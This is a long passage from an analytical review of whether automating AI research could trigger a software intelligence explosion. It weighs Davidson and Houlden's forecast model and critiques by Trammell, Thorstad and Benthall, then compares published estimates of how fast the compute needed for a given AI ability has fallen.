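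**Distance to the limits.** Software must stop improving at some point, since no program could make a pocket calculator think like a top scientist. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train. A human brain uses an estimated 10^24 FLOP in a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning. They widen this estimate to between 100 and a million times.

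They then list ways to beat human learning and guess at the gain from each. The largest gain is from more data, at 10 to 100,000 times, because the brain sees little data for its vast number of connections. Better data might give a gain of 3 to 300 times, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints 3 to 100 times. The smaller items include easier communication between AIs and fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm. They multiply all the gains together to get a factor of between 10^4 and 10^14, then lower the upper end to 10^10 because some gains may overlap.

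The total distance is then a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute per year. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that such gains would be far larger than any on record. The biggest example they cite is a 100-fold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

The last parameter, p, measures how much faster progress becomes when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles overnight. Its median of 0.3 is the product of two assumed values, 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α. At that median, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 23%. The value of p affects how sharply progress accelerates, but not whether it does.

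### What the forecast depends on

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. They express the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. Since the model holds compute fixed, three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
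|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

They round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. For comparison, the first ChatGPT came about three years after GPT-2, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came about three years after that. They think fitting 30 years of progress into one year would need a new paradigm or implausibly large efficiency gains.

Acceleration has little effect on the model's one-year results. If the pace of software progress jumped by a factor between 2 and 32 and then stayed constant, with no feedback and no limit, the chance of three years' progress in one year would be about 60%, and the chance of ten years' progress about 17%. These figures are almost the same as the model's, because runs that speed up roughly offset runs that slow down. Feedback matters more over four months, where a constant pace would give about a 21% chance of three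 years' progress and no chance of ten. The 60% figure therefore depends mainly on the guessed initial speed-up, and a reader could accept it while doubting that r is above 1.

In the model, r falls as software improves, and once it drops below 1, acceleration ends and progress slows. At the median, r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to software's limit, or just under two years' worth of progress. If r starts at 3.6, acceleration lasts for 72% of the distance. Davidson and Houlden admit that assuming a steady decline in r is arbitrary. Returns could collapse much earlier if further gains need experiments too large for the available chips, or hold up until software is almost at its limit.

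### Training runs that take months

One objection to a software intelligence explosion is that training a leading model takes months. Even if automated researchers found better algorithms every day, they would not get smarter until the next training run finished.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If new algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the training time to a third and still put ten times as much effective compute into the next model. Some improvements, such as better prompts and software tools around the model, also need no new training run.

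Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this trade slows acceleration. Under its median assumptions, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to halve the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is much larger if the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, because retraining then raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

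That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. The same research note models a sudden start, in which training runs still last 100 days when AI takes over the research. In one example, software becomes infinitely good in the model after 5 months without retraining, 16 months with retraining, and 10 months with retraining if the first run takes only 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining are large.

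The reply is persuasive that progress can accelerate, because developers can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. However, this works only if they can spread each run over more chips at once, and even on this argument a sudden explosion would take months longer.

### Limits on working in parallel

A stronger challenge is to the model's assumption about p, that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same percentage, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right. However many engineers join a robot factory, they will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to design, make and test changes in sequence.

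Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, proposes that research also depends on "parallelization technology", the tools that let many researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard model holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

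Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit, so past data can't easily show which of these will happen. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to measure when adding more agents stops helping. Automated researchers have an advantage because they can share code and context without years of education. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time gain, and he still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

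### Guesses inside a formal model

Critics of Davidson and Houlden's forecast argue that its equations, probability distributions and simulations hide how little evidence supports the inputs. They ask, for example, why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30, when 300 or 3 million might be equally possible. The paper offers no argument that rules out the larger numbers.

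This criticism is strongest for the ten-year forecast. In 40% of the simulations, the guessed limit is less than ten years of progress away, so those simulations cannot produce that outcome. A variant in which AI takes over research gradually also shows how much the inputs matter. With a median r of 1.7 and a more distant limit, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, but the chance of three years' progress hardly changes.

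Davidson and Houlden acknowledge these problems, calling the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and writing that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". They consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain. They also note that the model doesn't represent how AI would improve software, and that holding compute fixed probably makes the forecast too conservative.

Forethought's more recent *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises further doubts. It points out that developers now improve training data largely by drawing on human experts and human-built software, whereas AI that surpasses people will have to create better data from scratch, which is harder. Forethought expects this to slow every step by a similar proportion, perhaps 50%, so each step could still be faster than the last. In Jones's formula, this lowers θ and leaves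 r unchanged. The argument fails if creating better data gets harder at each step, because that would raise β and lower r.

The same article describes a more serious threat, which is that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, because some efficiency gains depend on scale. That would halve r and, in Forethought's view, "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving the 2025 median of 1.2 would give 0.6, though this may count part of the effect twice, since Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r for fixed hardware. Other errors could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes some earlier analyses of a software explosion as relying on overly conservative estimates.

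### When chips and the economy grow too

Even if r for software is below 1, AI progress could accelerate if automation also expands the supply of chips. Suppose r is 0.8 and λ is 1. Each doubling of software then takes about 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips only doubles. If the stock grows by 19% over the same period, the workforce grows enough to keep progress at the same pace. If the stock grows by more than that, progress accelerates.

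Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops that could accelerate AI progress. It puts the chance that software alone can sustain acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a model of the wider economy. Research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so a low r in software does not by itself rule out explosive growth.

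In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of research in other sectors. Simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances fast enough, but much of the disagreement with sceptics is about whether it will.

This claim is broader than the original, and it allows for a slower explosion. A 19% increase in the number of chips is easy to imagine over a year, but not over the 11 days that the first doubling of software takes in Davidson and Houlden's median case. If r for software is below 1, the pace of acceleration would depend on how quickly companies can build chip factories and power plants.

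## The view that rising costs will hold progress back

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion can accept that AI will do most AI research. They doubt that the extra effort will be enough, because improvements may become so much harder to find that r, the returns to research, starts below 1 or soon falls below it. AI companies have worked at today's scale for only a few years, so much of the sceptics' evidence comes from older technologies with longer records.

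### The economic record

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, assembled the best-known evidence. (Jones is the economist whose formula gives the definition of r.) They divide growth into two parts:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

If research productivity stayed constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. So if the number of researchers in a field keeps rising but the field grows no faster, its research productivity must be falling.

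To estimate the effective number of researchers, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so that pay rises don't count as extra research. They compare this number with a measure of progress suited to each field. For the whole US economy, they use growth in total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital produces. For crops, they use yield per acre.

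Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They collected the research budgets of more than 35 companies, from specialists such as Intel to conglomerates such as Toshiba. They counted each conglomerate's budget in proportion to the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors. Chip density kept doubling at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

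Drug research shows a similar decline. According to Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), research effort in the pharmaceutical industry has grown ninefold since 1970, while the number of new drugs US regulators approve each year has shown little trend. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered. The economists acknowledge that this measure is crude because it counts minor and major drugs equally.

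Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". This slightly exaggerates a solid general pattern, since one of their two measures for cotton shows research productivity rising by about 2% a year. They worried that graduate wages might be a poor guide, because the average graduate may have become less talented as more people went to college, but two other wage series gave broadly similar results.

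### What the record implies for r

Falling research productivity does not by itself mean that r is below 1. If λ is 1 in Jones's formula, research productivity equals θA^(−β), so β is the annual percentage fall in research productivity divided by the annual percentage growth of the technology. The returns to research are then 1/β. These figures use one of the alternative wage series:

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | Returns to research (r) |
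|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of chip manufacturing | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Research productivity fell somewhat faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. But r is more than ten times as high for chips, because chip density grew by about 35% a year while the economy's productivity grew by less than 2%. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the research workforce grew 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the last. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity takes about 5.7 times as much research as the last.

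Part of the gap arises because the two measures count different things. Chip density is an engineering quantity, and a chip with twice as many transistors is not worth twice as much to its users. Total factor productivity comes closer to measuring economic value, and it averages over industries such as hairdressing, where research has changed little. Chips also benefited from work that may not appear in company budgets, including research by the firms that build chip-making equipment.

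Neither number is an estimate for AI software. Chips are an optimistic comparison, because few technologies have improved so fast for so long. But software efficiency is also an engineering quantity, and acceleration depends more on efficiency than on the economic value of the result.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest use of this evidence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he argues against the idea that self-improving AI will accelerate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and thinks its defenders have offered little.

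He compares research to fishing out a pond, and expects AI researchers to run into the same problem as human ones because fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents". He allows a partial exception because human researchers have to master a growing body of existing knowledge before they can add to it, and AI would find this much easier.

Thorstad expects other obstacles. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Physical limits also end long trends. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

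Even accelerating growth can slow down. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The population is now about 8 billion and growing more slowly than it was then.

Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a constant outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months. Bostrom described this rate as roughly in line with Moore's law plus improvements in software. Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, as Bloom and colleagues showed, and that intelligence did not double along with the hardware. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

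The objection about effort is correct but makes little difference. Bostrom's scenario assumes β is zero, while in the chip record it is about 0.2. With r at 5, the scenario still leads to an explosion once AI does all the work.

Thorstad also concludes that hardware gains have become more recalcitrant, which is true per doubling but false per unit. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the research by Bloom and colleagues, counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, a 32-million-fold increase, and assumes that the latest doubling took 25 times as many researchers as the first. The latest doubling added about 32 million times as much density as the first, so the effort per unit of density fell by a factor of more than a million. If intelligence were proportional to density, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense would have fallen by the same factor.

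Thorstad's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research finding that exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. This pattern is partly due to how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Still, he is right that nobody should assume twice the computing power makes a system twice as intelligent.

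### Researchers who can be copied

More efficient software lets more AI workers run on the same hardware, even if they are no more intelligent. This has no precedent in the economic record. Denser chips did not produce more chip engineers, so chip companies had to hire them, and their research workforce grew by only about 7% a year.

If each doubling of chip density had also doubled the number of researchers, with λ still at 1, each doubling would have needed 14% more work than the last but had twice the workforce. Successive doublings would then have taken about 24, 14, 8 and 4.5 months. Under the same assumption, productivity growth in the economy as a whole would still slow. Productivity takes about 42 years to double, and the next doubling would take about 120 years even with twice as many researchers.

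This also answers Thorstad's argument that even a small rate of diminishing returns has a very large effect over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but growth in the workforce compounds too. At the rate seen in chips, the work per doubling rises about 15-fold over 20 doublings, while a workforce that doubles each time grows about a million-fold. Thorstad acknowledges that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces and leaves open how much research AI could supply.

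His argument is more convincing on whether acceleration can last. Even if r has been favourable for several decades, it may not stay so for the next twenty doublings, and many forecasters think that Moore's law has ended or will end this decade. AI software could follow the same course, with r staying well above 1 until the field nears some limit and then falling.

However, the argument is much weaker against modest forecasts. Thorstad himself says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The argument does little to weaken Davidson and Houlden's forecast of three years' progress in one, because that forecast depends mainly on the initial speed-up from automation.

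### Benthall's linear growth

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works directly with Bostrom's equation. Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, assumes that research effort has a fixed part, which people supply, and a part that grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence as well. With A standing for intelligence and a, a₀, b and b₀ for positive constants, the result takes one line:

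dA/dt = (aA + a₀) / (bA + b₀) → a/b as A becomes large

The constants a₀ and b₀ matter less as A grows, and the A in the numerator cancels the A in the denominator. Intelligence then grows linearly, by the same amount each year, and there is no explosion. This is the case in Jones's formula where β is 2 and r is 0.5.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that recalcitrance rises exactly in proportion to intelligence. Like Thorstad, Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise because the easy improvements come first. This is plausible, but it does not determine how steeply recalcitrance rises. If recalcitrance grew only in proportion to the square root of intelligence, intelligence would eventually grow with the square of time. And if effort grew with the square of intelligence, perhaps because a more capable AI also attracted more money and chips, intelligence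 would grow exponentially even if recalcitrance rose as Benthall assumes.

Benthall also writes, mistakenly, that Bostrom does not mention the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives brain emulation as an example of rising recalcitrance and argues that research effort could grow faster than recalcitrance does.

The main disagreement is about which of the two grows faster, and Bostrom offers little support for his view. One contributor to *Superintelligence 6* agreed that a promising project would attract more effort, but saw a large gap between attracting effort and being able to rival the rest of the world in improving itself. Projects often attract more effort without reaching that point. Bostrom gave no figures for how much the effort would grow or when the AI itself would contribute most of it.

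### Limits on prediction

Benthall's second argument does not depend on any growth curve. He reasons that an intelligent system has to make predictions, including predictions about which changes would improve it. If better algorithms can improve prediction only up to a point, the same is true of intelligence.

He models prediction with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of new data. A system that works this way can improve in four respects:

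- **Accuracy.** Most systems only approximate the calculation, so they can get closer to the exact answer. Once the calculation is exact, no further improvement is possible.
- **Speed.** A better algorithm can produce the answer sooner, up to the limit that the hardware sets.
- **Starting assumptions.** The system begins with a prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to improve these without data.
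- **Data.** More informative data improves predictions without any fixed limit. But the system has to get the data from the outside world, and how hard that is depends on its surroundings.

Benthall concludes that a system trying to improve itself would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that neither is solely under its control.

A limit on accuracy or speed could prevent an intelligence explosion only if today's systems are close to it, and Benthall does not estimate how close they are. Exact Bayesian calculation takes far too much computation for most realistic problems, which suggests that approximations could still improve a lot. The point about starting assumptions is also weaker in practice than in the model. Developers build assumptions into a system when they choose its architecture, and they compare architectures by testing them. In Benthall's terms, this counts as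 learning from data, but an AI could generate that data on its own computers, much as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

The need for data from the outside world is a more serious constraint. An AI can't learn how a new drug affects patients by rewriting its own code, and a trial takes time no matter how clever its designer is. Forethought's concern that AI will have to create better training data from scratch is a modern version of the same problem. Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and it is best read as a reason to track data and hardware as closely as algorithms.

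Some researchers now think that compute will limit progress more than any shortage of ideas, because automated researchers may have too few chips to test their ideas at full scale. Anson Ho of Epoch AI leans towards this view and doubts that AI progress will accelerate wildly, but he still sees roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency within a single year.

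## How fast the computing needed for a given ability has fallen

Estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about 1.7-fold, for image recognition in the 2010s, to about 60-fold, for language models since 2023. A 100,000-fold gain in a single year would be far larger than any of these. Researchers make these estimates either by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed score or by fitting a formula to data from many models.

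### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked a fixed score in image recognition. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained newer networks from open-source code and counted the compute each one needed to match that accuracy. These networks set successive records:

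| Network | Total efficiency gain | Reduction in compute per pass | Reduction in passes through the training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogleNet | 4.3 | 0.38 | 11 |
| MobileNet v1 | 11 | 1.35 | 8.2 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 21 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 25 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 44 | 2 | 22 |

The total reduction in compute is the reduction in passes multiplied by the reduction in compute per pass, apart from rounding. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so total compute fell by a factor of only 4.3.

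Efficiency rose by a factor of 44 over seven years. That is about five and a half doublings, or one roughly every 15 months. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling time of 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Under Moore's law, hardware became about 11 times more efficient over the same seven years.

Small choices about training affect the measured gain. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30 times instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast the newer networks learn, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

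The choice of target score matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, tried several targets on their own data. The compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, but the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, which would be a roughly 250,000-fold gain per year. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms appear to save little. It might never reach a hard target at any realistic scale, in which case almost all of the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

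### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method compares models with different scores, so it needs no fixed target. Suppose researchers have data on three models:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 10^22 | 40 |
| B | 2020 | 10^23 | 50 |
| C | 2022 | 10^23 | 60 |

Models A and B come from the same year, so the 10-point gap between them comes from the tenfold difference in compute. Models B and C used the same compute, so the 10-point gap between them comes from two years of better software, or 5 points a year. One year of software progress therefore adds half as many points as a tenfold increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold increase is a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

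Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate formula of this kind to image-recognition models, extending an existing dataset of 124. They found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25 months. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, with an interval of 1.4 to 10 times. They attribute Hernandez and Brown's slower rate partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target.

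Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicts the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, another long-established collection of English text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how prediction error falls as models grow:

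L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of training text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the data. To account for change over time, they replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially even if the real ones stay the same.

Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data (N × D), so the two growth rates add. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tested about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best together gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

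This trend, extended from 2014 to 2023, implies that better software had the same effect as increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation and note that they did not observe gains as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

### Estimates from newer models

These older figures cover only the first stage of training, and their data stop in 2023. Most of the newer estimates are higher.

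Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied the fixed-score method to language models from 2023 to 2025. Scher measured ability with an index averaging ten benchmarks, then fitted a line through the record-setting models at each of a dozen score levels. The computing needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line. It fell 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title, on an average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

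This is a rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. Catching up may be easier than leading, because followers know that the goal is reachable and can train on the leading model's outputs. Scher adds that the rate could instead be higher for the leading models, because better algorithms might be worth a larger multiple of compute if extra compute brings those models steeply diminishing returns.

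In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used the formula method. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much compute alone improves ability, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation shares one set of methods and data. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to software. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 6 a year, but the factor ranges from 1 to 50 across the Llama generations.

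A third estimate uses a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared time horizon with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They estimated that the computing needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

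Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence in 2026. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 10 each year when all training compute is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that this is a rough judgment and that he might give a different number on another day.

| Estimate | Models covered | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
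|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | No interval |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Scher, overall view | Language, 2023–2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language | 3.5 times | 2 to 40 |
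| Ho's best guess, 2026 | Language | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The intervals are of different kinds, and some are probably too narrow. Epoch AI recalculated the 2024 interval with updated data and got a wider one, between 1.5 and 64 times a year, although the central estimate stayed at about 3.

### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Drawing a fixed-score line requires several models with similar scores and known training compute, but developers often keep their compute secret. Scher's line for an index score of 45 is based on six models released within seven months, and it falls 30,000-fold a year. The line for a score of 50 is based on two models and falls only 2.1-fold a year.

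In an even stranger case from the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would be a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. More likely, xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the result it got.

A commenter on Scher's post suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had inflated the results in the same way. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter accepted the correction but still considered the method unreliable, because the results vary so much with choices that shouldn't matter. The two largely agreed about the near future, though. Scher forecast that matching one DeepSeek model a year later would take 20 times less compute, and the commenter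 forecast about 13 times less.

Formula fits have a different weakness. Compute and software have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. In the three-model example, only model B made this possible. Without it, researchers would know only that ten times the compute and two years of software progress together added 20 points. Software efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year if the compute added 15 of those points, but by a factor of about 32 a year if it added 5.

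Real estimates are nearly as sensitive. Ho and colleagues (2025) relied on 12 Llama models to find the value of compute. The first two Llama generations imply that the computing needed for a given ability fell by factors of 5 and 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies a factor of 20. They distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out. A plain regression on all the data, which doesn't try to separate the two trends, also gave a factor of 20 a year.

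Parker Whitfill raised another objection, to the 2024 language-model estimate. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Suppose model B's developer had more funding than model A's and also better methods, which account for 4 of the 10 points between the two models. Ten times the compute then accounts for only 6 points. If model C came from the same developer as B, software still added 5 points a year, but that gain is now equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(5/6), or about 6.8, each year instead of by 3.2. If the better-funded developer had worse methods, the error would go the other way.

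According to Epoch AI, Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. If this refers to the exponential rate, a tripling every year would become a gain of about 13% a year. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

Most benchmarks also stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers have to combine several tests to follow a long trend. Developers may also train for popular tests, which makes newer models look more capable than they are in ordinary use. Ho and colleagues checked for this in 2025 by comparing scores on tests that leading developers publicize with scores on tests that they don't, and found a small difference that was not statistically significant.

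Despite all this, several independent approaches find that software efficiency has grown by a few times a year or more, and direct comparisons between models give similar results. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this difference corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that software efficiency has barely improved, but not to determine whether the gain is closer to 3 or 10 times a year.

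### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and, since late 2024, to reason at length before it answers. The 2024 estimate leaves out this later training, and the newer estimates include only part of it, because developers publish little about how much compute it uses.

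Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models improved efficiency by roughly 10 times on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Epoch AI also lists a 2023 estimate by Tom Davidson and others that individual techniques applied after pretraining usually gave gains of 5 to 30 times. Anthropic has estimated the yearly gain from such techniques at 3 times, but it describes the figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

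A tenfold gain from one innovation happens once, but it equals a full year of progress at Ho's best guess, so the arrival of reasoning models could explain much of the gap between the older and newer estimates. If so, the rate would fall again unless developers keep finding improvements of that size.

The timing is less clear than this account suggests. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but April 2024 was several months before reasoning models became common. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The scores also reflect more compute as well as better software.

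Reasoning models also use much more compute each time they answer. Scher counts only training compute and gives each model its score at the highest reasoning effort, so newer models look more efficient partly because compute has shifted from training to use. Scher thinks this matters little for dangerous abilities, since running a model is cheap compared with the budgets of people who might misuse it. One study found that a language model could develop a working cyberattack for about $24. This argument is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't apply to automated research, where the cost of running a model determines how many automated researchers a developer can afford.

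### Training a model and running it

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that people often treat measurements of different things as if they confirmed each other. He gives three examples:

- Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8 months.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress is worth about 4 times a year.
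- Gundlach and colleagues estimated in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3 times a year.

The first two figures are for training, and the third is for running a trained model. Byrnes accepts the third figure and attributes it mainly to distillation, in which developers use large models to train small ones, so the small models improve as the large ones do.

He is more sceptical about the training figures. He attributes the 8-month estimate largely to a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs. Amodei's rate would compound to about a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible, and he suspects that it includes some gains twice. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' capacity, then buy more chips and see this drop to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers restore it to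 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, although the company is only using its new hardware as well as it used the old. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

As a rough check, Byrnes compared GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent small model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or by half every 9 months. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware. That leaves a factor of 100 for better software and data, enough to halve the cost roughly every 13 months. This is one comparison at a low level of ability, and Byrnes guessed how to divide the total, but it suggests that cost figures can overstate software progress if they include cheaper hardware.

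Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, but the price per token can overstate how fast running costs have fallen. By Scher's weighted average, the price per token for a given benchmark score has fallen about 82-fold a year. Reasoning models write far more tokens, however, and *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of completing a whole benchmark fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. Removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition leaves its estimate of 3-fold a year.

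Models can become more efficient to train but less efficient to use. Scher compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, because it used many more tokens at a similar price per token.

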